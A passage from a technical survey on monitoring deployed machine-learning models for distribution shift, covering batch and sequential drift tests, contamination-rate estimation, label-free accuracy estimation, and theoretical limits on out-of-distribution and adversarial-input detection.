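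The calculation assumes that the operator knows the ordinary mean almost exactly. If they estimate it from a validation batch of the same size as the new one, each batch needs about twice as many inputs. The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent. Thirty frames from one second of video show nearly the same scene, so they carry much less information than thirty separate images.

### Four ways to compare two batches

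A batch test compares recent inputs with a reference batch, usually validation data. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both batches came from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on one feature at a time. For every value z, it computes the share of each batch that lies at or below z, and it takes the largest gap between the two shares:

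D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

For example, if 30% of the reference images but 45% of the new ones have a brightness below 100, D is at least 0.15. With 500 images in each batch, a D above about 0.086 is significant at the 5% level.

Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm. With 32 independent features, each tested at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of features, so each test uses a level of 0.16% and the overall chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

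Tests that check each feature separately miss changes in how the features vary together. Suppose that letters about bills used to be long and complaints short, and that the pattern then reverses. If half of the letters are about bills and half are complaints both before and after the change, the distributions of length and topic can both stay the same.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once. It uses a kernel k, a function that gives a pair of inputs a similarity close to 1 if they are near each other and close to 0 if they are far apart. The statistic is

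MMD² = mean k within the reference batch + mean k within the new batch − 2 × mean k between the batches

If the batches come from the same distribution, inputs are on average as similar across batches as within them, and MMD² is close to zero. Average similarities of 0.5 within each batch and 0.4 between them give an MMD² of 0.2. To check whether 0.2 is unusual, the test pools the two batches, splits them at random many times and recomputes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits that give at least 0.2. Computing every pairwise similarity is slow for large batches, because ten times as many inputs make a hundred times as many pairs.

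A domain classifier is a network trained to tell old inputs from new ones. The operator trains it on half of each batch and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, its accuracy should be close to 50%. On 1,000 held-out inputs, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. The classifier can also rank the inputs by how typical they are of the new batch, which helps a person see what has changed.

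The remaining approach uses the deployed model's own outputs. For a classifier with ten classes, each input gives ten softmax probabilities, and the operator runs a separate KS test on each class's probabilities. A cruder version counts how often the model predicts each class and compares the counts using a chi-squared test. If the model that routes letters used to send 12% of them to one department and now sends 20%, this test can detect the change without anyone checking whether the routing is correct.

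### Experiments with batch tests

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared tests for detecting shift in *Failing Loudly*, and much later work builds on their comparison. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotated images, missing classes and adversarial changes. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the new images. They varied the number of new images from 10 to 10,000 and recorded how often each test detected the shift at the 5% significance level.

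| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on softmax probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Chi-squared on predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the softmax probabilities performed best overall. This was unexpected because the theory behind that approach assumes that only the class proportions change. The domain classifier did badly on small batches, which gave it little data to learn from. Results varied widely between shifts. With 1,000 images, the softmax test always detected medium image distortions combined with a missing class, but detected weak noise only 10% of the time.

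The share of affected images mattered as much. With 100 images, the softmax test detected 64% of shifts that affected every image and 25% of those that affected one image in ten. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, and their results for noise follow the square law closely. The median p-value of the KS tests on pixels fell below 5% at 50 images when all of them were noisy, and at 200 images when half were. When one image in ten was noisy, the law predicts that 5,000 images are needed. The tests did not detect the noise at 1,000 images but did at 10,000, the next size they tried.

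Both studies also included adversarial images, and the results depended on whether the test used pixels or the model's outputs. On CIFAR-10, Pullu and colleagues' KS tests on pixels detected none of the adversarial shifts with 1,000 images, and MMD on pixels detected 7%. In the original study, the softmax test detected 83%, also with 1,000 images, averaged over both image collections. Small changes to an image can alter the model's answers but barely affect the pixel statistics. However, the attacks were simple, and Rabanser and colleagues do not present their tests as a defence against a determined attacker.

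More recent experiments used shifts closer to those of real systems. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another, where its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Six scores for single images, including the maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance, had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images mostly improved as the window grew, and one relative of the KS test flagged nearly all shifted windows of 16, which is consistent with the formula. An AUROC of 0.77 corresponds to a d of about 1.06 if the scores follow bell curves, and since every image in these windows came from the new collection, about eight images should be enough. At a contamination rate of 10%, it would take nearly 800. Almansour and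 Tonguz's measure for the window tests counts alarms only on shifted windows, so it does not show how often the tests would raise false alarms.

Pullu and colleagues, who work mainly at the online retailer Trendyol, tested detectors of drift (a shift that develops in a data stream) on a table of 137.5 million rows from the company's recommendation system. They simulated concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), by changing an artificial label in some rows and leaving the features alone. The detectors had access to both the label and the features. The researchers divided the table into 50 stretches of about 2.75 million rows and compared each with a fixed reference sample. In the stronger scenarios, where 5% to 10% of labels changed, a fast approximation of MMD raised an alarm in 80.4% of the affected stretches and 3.2% of the others. They had set its threshold partly on the same unaffected stretches,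 so the 3.2% understates the false-alarm rate to expect on new data.

The KS tests raised an alarm in every stretch, affected or not, because identifier columns, whose values differ between any two parts of the table, dominated the result. No test was reliable when fewer than 0.6% of labels changed. The main reason is probably that the table varies naturally from one stretch to the next, and collecting more rows does not remove that variation. Chance variation is unlikely to be the main reason, since each stretch had millions of rows.

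No single distance suits every kind of change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) compares several on simulated data and recommends MMD or KS for a change in the mean, and other distances for a change in the variance or in the correlations between features. An operator who does not know which kind of change to expect may need to run more than one test, which raises the number of false alarms.

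### Tests on a continuing stream

An operator who runs a 5% test on a fresh batch every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, even if nothing changes. Some popular rules raise false alarms far more often. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records without any drift. One rule it tested uses the population stability index, a measure common in banking, which sorts each feature into bins and compares the share of records in each bin before and after. With the customary threshold of 0.2, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch held 50 records, and on 1.6 days on average when it held 200. The threshold is the same for every batch size, but chance variation makes the index larger in small batches. With ten bins and no drift, the index averages about 9/n for a batch of n records, which is 0.18 for 50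 records and already close to the threshold.

The KS and MMD tests raised fewer than one false alarm in 30 days. Singh says the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed tables list the same counts with and without it, so the experiment doesn't support that claim.

Sequential tests update a running total with every input, so they can raise an alarm at any point instead of waiting for a fixed batch. They can also track a single user's queries, which may look suspicious only as a series.

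#### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from 1954. It adds up the scores after subtracting an allowance k from each, and never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + s_t − k)

The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a limit h. For standardised scores with k = 0.5 and h = 5, the total loses 0.5 per step on average on ordinary inputs and stays near zero. In a fog bank with d = 2, it gains 1.5 per step on average and reaches the limit after about four frames. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long run of ordinary inputs does not build up a deficit that would delay a later alarm.

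With independent, normally distributed scores, these settings give a false alarm about once every 900 ordinary frames, or every 30 seconds at 30 frames per second. Raising h to 10 lengthens the interval to about 140,000 frames, or 78 minutes, and increases the fog alarm's delay only from about four frames to seven.

The allowance k determines which changes CUSUM can find, and it should be about half the shift in the mean that the operator wants to detect. At a contamination rate of 2%, the stream's mean rises by only 0.04, so with k = 0.5 the total still falls on average and the test has almost no power. An operator who wants to catch both fog banks and a low rate of odd inputs can run two totals with different allowances.

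#### Conformal test martingales

CUSUM's false-alarm rate depends on the distribution of the scores, which the operator may not know. Conformal test martingales need only the ranks of the scores. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes these martingales as a game in which a gambler bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

The first step turns each new score into a conformal p-value, the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high. If four of 99 reference scores are higher than the new one, the p-value is picked at random between 0.04 and 0.05. The new input then joins the comparison set. If the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable, each new score is equally likely to take any rank. The p-values are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1, for any scoring method and any distribution of scores.

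The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each p-value appears, they choose a stake b between −1 and 1, and the p-value then multiplies their wealth by

1 + b(p − 0.5)

With b = −1, the bettor gains from small p-values. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If p is uniform, the average multiplier is 1 for any stake, so no strategy has a positive expected profit. If strange inputs start to arrive and p stays near 0.05, the wealth passes 100 after 13 inputs.

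The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches a chosen level c. If nothing has changed, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/c, even if the operator checks after every input for years. To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 100. A fair game remains fair under such a rule, so the expected wealth at any later date is still 1. Because the wealth is never negative, a more than 1% chance of having stopped with at least 100 would raise the expected wealth above 1, which is impossible. A 5% test repeated daily lacks this guarantee because each day brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

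The guarantee limits false alarms but not the delay before detection. A bettor who always staked b = −1 would lose wealth over time unless more than about one input in nine were contaminated, because p-values from ordinary inputs reduce the wealth between wins. Smaller stakes can increase wealth when contamination is rarer, but slowly. Prinster and colleagues use a strategy that divides the wealth among several stakes and moves it between them.

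Exchangeability is also a strict assumption. Images from a camera that runs day and night are not exchangeable, since after a dark image the next one is more likely to be dark too. The martingale may therefore raise an alarm at an ordinary sunset. This does not violate the guarantee, which covers only streams in which the order carries no information.

WATCH addresses part of this problem by allowing for mild covariate shift. A second network estimates how much more common each kind of input has become, and these estimates weight the reference scores in the p-value. For example, if 5% of the reference images were misty and half of the current ones are, each misty reference image gets a weight of 10 and each clear one about 0.53, so a new misty image is compared mainly with other misty images. A mild shift therefore leaves the weighted p-values roughly uniform and raises no alarm. If the new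 inputs lie far outside the reference data, weighting can't correct for the shift, and the wealth grows.

In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues brightened some of the CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level of brightening, with more than half of the images still clean, while the weighted one did so only at the strongest level, with 30% clean. On three tabular datasets with a harmful concept shift, martingales needed about 115 to 190 inputs to raise an alarm. An earlier method that tracks the model's errors needed 475 to 813 with the same 1% limit on false alarms.

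WATCH's main martingale needs the correct labels soon after each prediction, because its score is the size of the model's error. A companion martingale uses nearest-neighbour distances and needs only the inputs, but it detects any covariate shift, harmful or not. When labels are available, comparing the two helps diagnose the change. If both react, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the main one reacts, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

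Many operators don't need a guarantee over unlimited time. Prinster and colleagues also apply the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a relative of CUSUM, to the martingale. This procedure guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least c inputs. With c set at 20,000, it shortened the delays to about 102 to 157 inputs.

### Estimating the contamination rate

A test reports that the stream has changed, but an operator also wants to know by how much. The alarms of an ordinary single-input detector can provide an estimate. Let F be the false-alarm rate, D the detection rate and A the share of all inputs that raise an alarm. Because the stream is a mixture of ordinary and contaminated inputs,

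A = (1 − ε)F + εD

Solving for ε gives

ε = (A − F)/(D − F)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If 6.5% of inputs raise an alarm, with F = 5% and D = 80%, the estimate is (6.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 2%. On 10,000 inputs, chance variation in the alarm rate gives a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 2.6%. This assumes F is known exactly. If the operator measured F on 10,000 validation inputs, the interval widens to about 1.1% to 2.9%.

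Counting alarms is also a good way to test for rare contamination. In the earlier example with d = 2, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 64% of contaminated inputs if the scores are normally distributed. A test on the number of alarms needs about 3,200 inputs, compared with 5,400 for a test on the mean score. The mean test needs more because the mean includes all the random variation among ordinary scores, most of which the threshold removes.

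The weak point of the estimate is D, which depends on what the contaminated inputs are. The developers may have measured a D of 80% on simulated fog, while the real problem is a cracked lens, whose images the detector flags only 20% of the time. A true contamination rate of 2% then produces an alarm rate of 5.3%, from which the formula, using 80%, gives an estimated contamination rate of only 0.4%. If an adaptive attacker reduces D to the level of F, their inputs do not change the alarm rate.

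An error in F has the opposite effect. If the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6% because ordinary inputs have become slightly more varied, the formula gives a contamination rate of 1.3% for a clean stream.

A lower bound on ε avoids the problem with D. No detection rate can exceed 100%, so ε is at least (A − F)/(1 − F), apart from chance variation. In the example this is 1.5/95, or 1.6%, whatever the contaminated inputs are. There is no comparable upper bound, because any number of inputs could be contaminated in a way that goes undetected.

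### Estimating accuracy without labels

Contamination matters mostly because it causes errors, but some shifts cause few. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the training and test images of MNIST, which researchers had treated as samples from one source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but the difference did not harm the classifier.

Several methods therefore estimate the model's accuracy on new inputs directly. None can succeed without some assumption about the shift, but the assumptions differ.

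Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, assumes that the link between confidence and correctness stays the same. The developers choose a confidence threshold such that the share of validation inputs above it equals the validation accuracy. If the model is right on 92% of validation inputs, then 92% of them have a confidence above the threshold. In operation, the developers estimate accuracy as the share of new inputs above the threshold, so if that share falls to 85%, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The method can handle a uniformly overconfident model, because the threshold corrects for the bias. It fails when a shift makes the model confident and wrong, as when the runway network draws a box around a landing pad with high confidence.

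Disagreement between two classifiers sets a lower bound on their combined error. If they give different answers on 20% of inputs, at least one is wrong on each of those inputs, so their error rates add up to at least 20% and the worse classifier is wrong on at least 10%. Agreement doesn't show that either is right, because both may make the same mistake. Estimating accuracy from disagreement therefore requires assuming that the classifiers tend to err on different inputs.

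Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, train a small model on labelled held-out data to combine outputs such as the classifier's maximum logit, energy and entropy into a probability that the classifier is right. The average of these probabilities over a batch estimates the classifier's accuracy on that batch. The filter then compares the new batch with the test data, allowing accuracy to drop by up to a margin m that the user chooses.

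The null hypothesis of an ordinary test is that nothing has changed, so a small batch tends to pass. The filter's null hypothesis is that accuracy has dropped by more than m, and the model is declared suitable only if the data reject it. If m is 5 percentage points and the estimated drop is 2, the model passes when the estimate is uncertain by 1 point either way, but the result is "inconclusive" when it is uncertain by 4. This seems the better default for a safety monitor.

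Pouget and colleagues report that the filter detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3 percentage points on satellite images of land use. Its error guarantee holds only if the estimated probabilities are also right on the new data, and they acknowledge that nobody can ensure this without assumptions about the shift. They suggest periodic checks on some labelled data and a correction to the margin.

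### Alarms for harmful shift only

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that monitoring should treat changed data and reduced performance as separate hypotheses. For medical models, they would first test whether the data has changed. If it has, they would then test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ set by clinicians. This second test normally needs labels, which in medicine may arrive months later or never.

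Detectron (2023) looks for changes in the inputs that harm a model's accuracy, without needing labels for the new inputs. It trains a second model, the critic, to disagree with the deployed model on the new inputs while matching it on familiar data. If the training data determine the answers on the new inputs, the critic can rarely disagree. Frequent disagreement suggests that the deployed model's answers on those inputs are partly arbitrary. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) tested Detectron on batches of only 10, 20 or 50 heart patients' records. The method has to train a critic for each check and needs the original training data, which privacy rules may make unavailable.

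*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui et al., 2025) presents D3M, which removes both requirements. Its classifier learns a distribution over possible logits for each input instead of a single set. Before deployment, D3M draws a batch of ordinary held-out inputs and samples many alternative sets of predictions for it. It measures how often each set differs from the classifier's usual answers and keeps the highest disagreement rate. It repeats this on many batches to find the normal range. After deployment, it computes the same rate for each new batch and raises an alarm if the result exceeds, for example, the 95th percentile of the rates from before deployment.

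Nguyen and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the shift, that D3M detects harmful changes and ignores harmless ones. They also report few false alarms on harmless shifts in experiments with images and hospital records. The method cannot detect a change in the correct labels that leaves the inputs unchanged. For example, if doctors adopt a new definition of a disease but the same kinds of patients arrive, the sampled predictions agree as often as before, even though the classifier is wrong more often.

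Labeling a few inputs closes part of this gap. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having a person label only the inputs that a domain classifier considers most typical of the new data. In their experiments, this gave a good approximation of the model's accuracy with only one label for every hundred to thousand inputs. Because the sample deliberately favors changed inputs, it may make the model look worse than it is on the whole stream if only a tenth of the stream has changed. For streams, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) estimates the model's average loss at every step and raises an alarm when the loss rises too far above its level before deployment, while limiting the probability of a false alarm.

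## Mathematical results on what can be detected

Every method so far assumes something about contaminated inputs, for instance that they lie far from the training data. Theorems can show which of these assumptions a detector does not need. In most of the results below, the developers have a sample from P, the distribution of ordinary inputs, but none from Q, the distribution of contaminated inputs.

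### Why a perfect density model is not enough

Suppose a generative model has learned the density p(x) of ordinary inputs perfectly. Flagging inputs with a low density seems the obvious thing to do. But the operator wants to know how probable it is that an input is contaminated, and by Bayes' rule this is

p(contaminated | x) = εq(x) / ((1 − ε)p(x) + εq(x))

where q is the density of contaminated inputs. This probability rises with the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), so no ranking of inputs beats a ranking by that ratio. The density p(x) supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues argue that, in general, it reveals nothing about the ratio.

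In their example, ordinary inputs follow the bell curve N(0,1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow N(2,1). The likelihood ratio is exp(2x − 2), which grows with x, so the best detector flags large values of x. Its AUROC is the probability that an OOD draw Y exceeds an ordinary draw X. The difference Y − X has mean 2 and variance 2, which gives Φ(2/√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The density p(x) falls in both directions from 0, so a density detector flags large values of |x|. |Y| exceeds |X| when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These two are independent and have the same distribution, so

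AUROC = 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855

The density detector does worse because it also flags inputs near −2, which are almost always ordinary.

If the OOD inputs came from N(−2,1) instead, the density detector would still score 0.855, but the detector that flags large x would score 0.079, far below chance. For an equal mixture of the two kinds of OOD input, ranking by |x|, as the density detector does, is optimal. The likelihood-ratio detector is better only if Q is already known.

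Li and colleagues add that a worse model of the ordinary data can be a better detector. Suppose the ordinary data follow N(0,1) and the developers model them as N(μ,1). The model is exact at μ = 0, but its detection of N(2,1) keeps improving as μ falls towards −∞. At μ = −1, the AUROC is already 0.919 against N(2,1), but it is 0.5 against N(−2,1).

Density also depends on the coordinates used to describe an input. If developers replace x with z = Φ(x), which loses no information, ordinary inputs become uniform between 0 and 1. All inputs then have the same density, including the OOD inputs, which also fall between 0 and 1, and the density detector's AUROC drops to 0.5. The likelihood ratio is the same in both coordinate systems, so its AUROC remains 0.921. For images, a similar choice arises between raw pixel values and their logarithms.

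One proposed remedy is to test whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. In 10,000 dimensions, a sample from a standard normal distribution nearly always lies about 100 units from the origin. The origin has the highest density, but samples almost never land near it, so a test based on distance from the origin flags it. Li and colleagues object that there is no particular reason to check distance rather than some other property. A test based on the average coordinate would pass the origin but flag the point whose coordinates are all 1, which passes the distance test because it is exactly 100 units from the origin.

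The right level of detail also depends on the purpose. In another example, the training images cover 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that captures breeds makes every dog look more suspicious than any cat. An operator who wants to catch other animals would do better with a model of two categories, dogs and cats.

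Density detectors can still work when q(x) is roughly constant across the inputs that might arrive, because ranking by low density then gives the same order as ranking by the likelihood ratio. Using a density detector therefore means assuming that contaminated inputs are spread evenly in whatever coordinates the developers used.

### No detector works for every Q

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and, at greater length, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could avoid such bets. An algorithm in their setting receives n labelled examples from P and outputs a rule that assigns each new input to a known class or labels it OOD. They call OOD detection learnable for a set of possible pairs (P, Q) if some algorithm approaches the best available rule as n grows, at a speed guaranteed for every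 pair in the set.

If the set contains all pairs, no algorithm succeeds, except in the trivial case where every available rule accepts and rejects the same inputs. The proof uses the overlap between P and Q. In the example with N(0,1) and N(2,1), the rule with the fewest errors flags inputs above

1 + ½ log((1 − ε)/ε)

At a contamination rate ε of 50% the threshold is 1, and at 2% it is 2.95. The training data come from P alone and contain no information about ε, so the algorithm must output the same rule in both cases, and that rule is wrong in at least one.

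Knowing ε removes this obstacle. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can then be learnable even for some pairs that overlap. Fang and colleagues also prove a version for AUROC, which does not depend on ε. In that version the obstacle is not knowing Q, because N(2,1) and N(−2,1) require opposite rankings but the training data look the same in both cases.

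Perhaps overlap is too harsh an assumption. A photograph of a landing pad is never also a photograph of a runway. Fang and colleagues therefore consider only pairs whose supports are disjoint, where the support is roughly the region in which a distribution can produce inputs. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- The class of rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can split in every possible way.
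- For every input, at least one rule rejects it.
- The number of inputs that a rule can accept has no upper limit.

Common neural networks meet these conditions when the input space is infinite. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension makes learning possible, so this result shows how much harder the problem becomes when one class is missing from the training data.

For fully connected networks, detection with disjoint supports is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images form a finite set, but there are about 10^7398 possible images even at the small size used in CIFAR-10. When the set is finite and the class of rules is rich enough, an algorithm can accept the inputs it saw in training and reject all others. This works once it has seen nearly every ordinary input, which will never happen with photographs.

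These theorems concern the worst case over a set of pairs, so detection may still be easy for a particular Q. When only a finite number of distributions P are possible, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable exactly when, for each P, a single rule is close to the best for P and for every Q that might accompany it. They advise designing different algorithms for different situations instead of expecting a universal one.

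### How much a gap between P and Q helps

Garov and Chaudhuri remove the restriction on the rules and let the algorithm determine from the examples when to stop collecting them, but disjoint supports are still insufficient.

The proof is roughly as follows. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose the algorithm stops after a million examples. Choose any point y in that range, and remove from P's support an interval around y so narrow that a million draws would probably miss it. Now let Q produce y every time. The supports of P and Q are disjoint, but the algorithm almost certainly receives the same data as it would if the interval had not been removed.

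Write a for the probability that the resulting rule accepts y. If the gap exists, the error rate is at least εa, because contaminated inputs get through. If it doesn't, y is an ordinary input that the rule rejects with probability 1 − a. Since y could have been any point, the error rate from false alarms is about (1 − ε)(1 − a). Lowering one error raises the other, and they are equal at a = 1 − ε. For every algorithm there is therefore a pair on which its expected error is at least

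ε(1 − ε)

At a contamination rate of 2%, this worst-case error is 1.96%, barely below the 2% error of a system that accepts everything. The same construction disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension might suffice when one rule works for P and every possible Q.

Detection becomes easier if the developers know that contaminated inputs always lie more than a distance τ from ordinary ones. The algorithm can then accept any input within τ of a training example. It never accepts a contaminated input, and false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the region of ordinary inputs. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold derived from τ rather than from a target false-alarm rate.

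The weakness is the number of examples. If the ordinary inputs fit in a region of diameter R in n dimensions, the proof covers the region with fewer than

M = (2√n · R/τ)^n

small cubes, and requires enough examples to reach every cube that contains a non-negligible share of P. With R = 10τ, M is 800 in two dimensions and about 10^18 in ten. For a tolerated error t, the proof uses (M/t) log(M/t) examples. At t = 1%, that is about 900,000 in two dimensions and 5 × 10^21 in ten, though fewer may be enough.

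Garov and Chaudhuri's "no free lunch" theorem shows that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. It concerns 3N points that could each be ordinary or contaminated, 2N of which are ordinary. For some arrangement of these points, an algorithm that sees N examples has an expected error of at least the smaller of ε and (1 − ε)/2, because it has no information about the rest. At ε = 2%, this bound is 2%, the same error as accepting everything. A ten-dimensional region with R = 10τ has room for nearly 10 million points that are more than τ apart, so in the worst case 3 million examples are too few to do better than having no detector.

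The problem may be easier for real data, because only the cubes that P occupies matter, and P occupies far fewer of them if ordinary inputs lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

The known gap can be replaced by other assumptions, such as a limit on how quickly the density of Q can change. That density is zero wherever ordinary inputs occur, so under this limit it must stay small nearby, and accepting a small neighbourhood of each training example lets through few contaminated inputs. The limit rules out a Q concentrated on a single input, as when an attacker sends the same tampered image every time. A similar limit on P also works, and it allows Q to be concentrated.

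Convexity alone does not prevent an algorithm from rejecting most ordinary inputs. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so an algorithm can safely accept everything inside the outline of the training examples. But if nearly all ordinary inputs lie exactly on the edge of a circle, the outline of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, and the algorithm rejects almost every new ordinary input. Requiring P to have a density rules this case out.

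The table lists Garov and Chaudhuri's results for two or more dimensions. All of them assume disjoint supports.

| Further assumption | Learnable if the algorithm decides when to stop | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Known minimum gap between P and Q | Yes | Only if ordinary inputs fit in a region of known size |
| Known limit on how fast the density of P or Q changes | Yes | Only if ordinary inputs fit in a region of known size |
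| Convex region of ordinary inputs | No | No |
| Convex region, and P has a density | Yes | No |

Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that practical detectors succeed because real data have convenient properties and because benchmarks don't use the worst Q. They suggest studying the average case instead, which seems reasonable for fog or a cracked lens. But an adaptive attacker looks for the worst Q, so the pessimistic results are more realistic for such attacks.

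### Detecting adversarial inputs

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a reduction for small tampering, meaning a way to turn a solution to detection into a solution to classification. Consider a classifier that can either name a class or raise an alarm. It is robust at distance r on an image if it classifies the original correctly without an alarm and, for every altered version within distance r, either gives the correct class or raises an alarm. Tramèr proved that anyone who has such a classifier can build another that never raises an alarm and is robust at distance r/2 on at least the same share of images.

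Given a possibly tampered image x′, the new classifier searches all images within r/2 of x′ for one on which the old system raises no alarm, and returns the class the old system assigns to that image. If the attacker moved the original image x by at most r/2, the search always succeeds, because x itself is in range and raises no alarm. Any image it finds is within r/2 of x′, and so within r of x. Because the old system raises no alarm on that image, the class it assigns is correct by assumption.

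A system that reliably detects changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel would therefore imply that a classifier can withstand changes of up to 4. Researchers have worked on robust classification for years with limited success, so anyone who claims near-perfect detection also implicitly claims to have solved much of that problem. Tramèr applied this check to more than a dozen published detectors. For most, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known one, which is a good reason to doubt them.

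The word "nearly" in the title refers partly to the computation the search requires. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by up to 4 levels gives about 10^2931 candidates. That is too many to search, so nobody can run the new classifier, and the theorem leaves open the possibility that a practical robust detector exists even if no practical robust classifier does. But the construction needs no further training examples, so if robust classification at r/2 is impossible with a given amount of data, robust detection at r is impossible with that amount too.

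A similar argument works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust at r/2, a detector can raise an alarm whenever the classifier's answer varies within r/2 of the input. This detector is robust at r. If an image is within r of the original, the midpoint between them is within r/2 of both. The classifier is right at the midpoint, so the detector raises an alarm if the classifier is wrong on the image.

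The theorem covers attacks of limited size, and it counts an attack as successful if a harmful alteration exists, even if finding one would take centuries. A detector might still protect a system by making attacks computationally hard to find. The theorem also does not apply to monitors that watch a user's whole series of queries.

### Accuracy cannot be read from inputs alone

Garg and colleagues, who proposed average thresholded confidence in 2022, also showed that no method can estimate accuracy without labels under every possible shift. Suppose the model that routes customers' letters has processed 10,000 new ones. Every letter may have gone to the right department, or the company may have reorganised so that every letter went to the wrong one. The letters and the model's outputs are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate. True accuracy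 is 100% in one case and 0% in the other, so the estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

An assumption about how the data have shifted can make it possible to estimate a model's accuracy without new labels. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for each input does not. If the validation data include every kind of input that now arrives, reweighting them to match the current mix is enough to estimate accuracy. For example, if a network that processes runway images is right on 95% of clear images and 60% of misty ones, and the current images are half clear and half misty, its accuracy is 77.5%. If snowy images start to arrive and the validation data contain none, assuming covariate shift is not enough, because the network's accuracy in snow can't be estimated from those data.

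Weaker statements hold without any assumptions, such as the lower bound on error that follows from disagreement between two classifiers. The theorem also doesn't apply once someone labels even a small random sample of the new inputs.

### Guarantees for models that can abstain

The negative results leave two approaches open. A detector could examine the unlabelled inputs it receives in operation, which carry information about Q, and its goal could be to avoid errors rather than to recognise every contaminated input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses both approaches.

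One result assumes that a rule from a known class with finite VC dimension d gives the correct answer for both ordinary and new inputs. The algorithm receives n labelled examples from the distribution of ordinary inputs and n unlabelled new inputs. An attacker with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the algorithm may choose the new inputs, which don't have to resemble the training data. The algorithm classifies some of them and abstains on the rest. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, both its error rate on the new inputs and the share of ordinary inputs it abstains on are at most about √(d/n).

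The algorithm first finds a rule h that fits the training data. It then looks for a rival rule in the class that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs, and it abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats this until it finds no more rivals. h must then be right on nearly all the remaining inputs, because otherwise the true rule would be a rival. The algorithm abstains on few ordinary inputs, because every rival agreed with h on the sample from P. Detectron's critic, described earlier, works on a similar principle.

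Suppose the class consists of intervals on a line. All training inputs between 2 and 5 were positive, and those below 1 or above 7 were negative. If many new inputs arrive near 6, the algorithm abstains on them, because some intervals that fit the training data include 6 and others don't. It labels an input of 100 negative rather than abstaining, because none of those intervals reaches that far. This is correct if the true rule is an interval, but could be a serious mistake otherwise. The guarantee therefore concerns model scope more than unfamiliarity, and it doesn't cover semantic shift, where no label in the list is correct.

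Finding the rivals can take an impractical amount of computation, even for simple classes. For a large neural network, d may also be in the millions or more, and √(d/n) is then informative only if n is much larger. Kalai and Kanade (2021) reduced the computational requirement to a somewhat easier learning problem and showed that the two problems are equivalent, so no version of this approach can require less computation than that.

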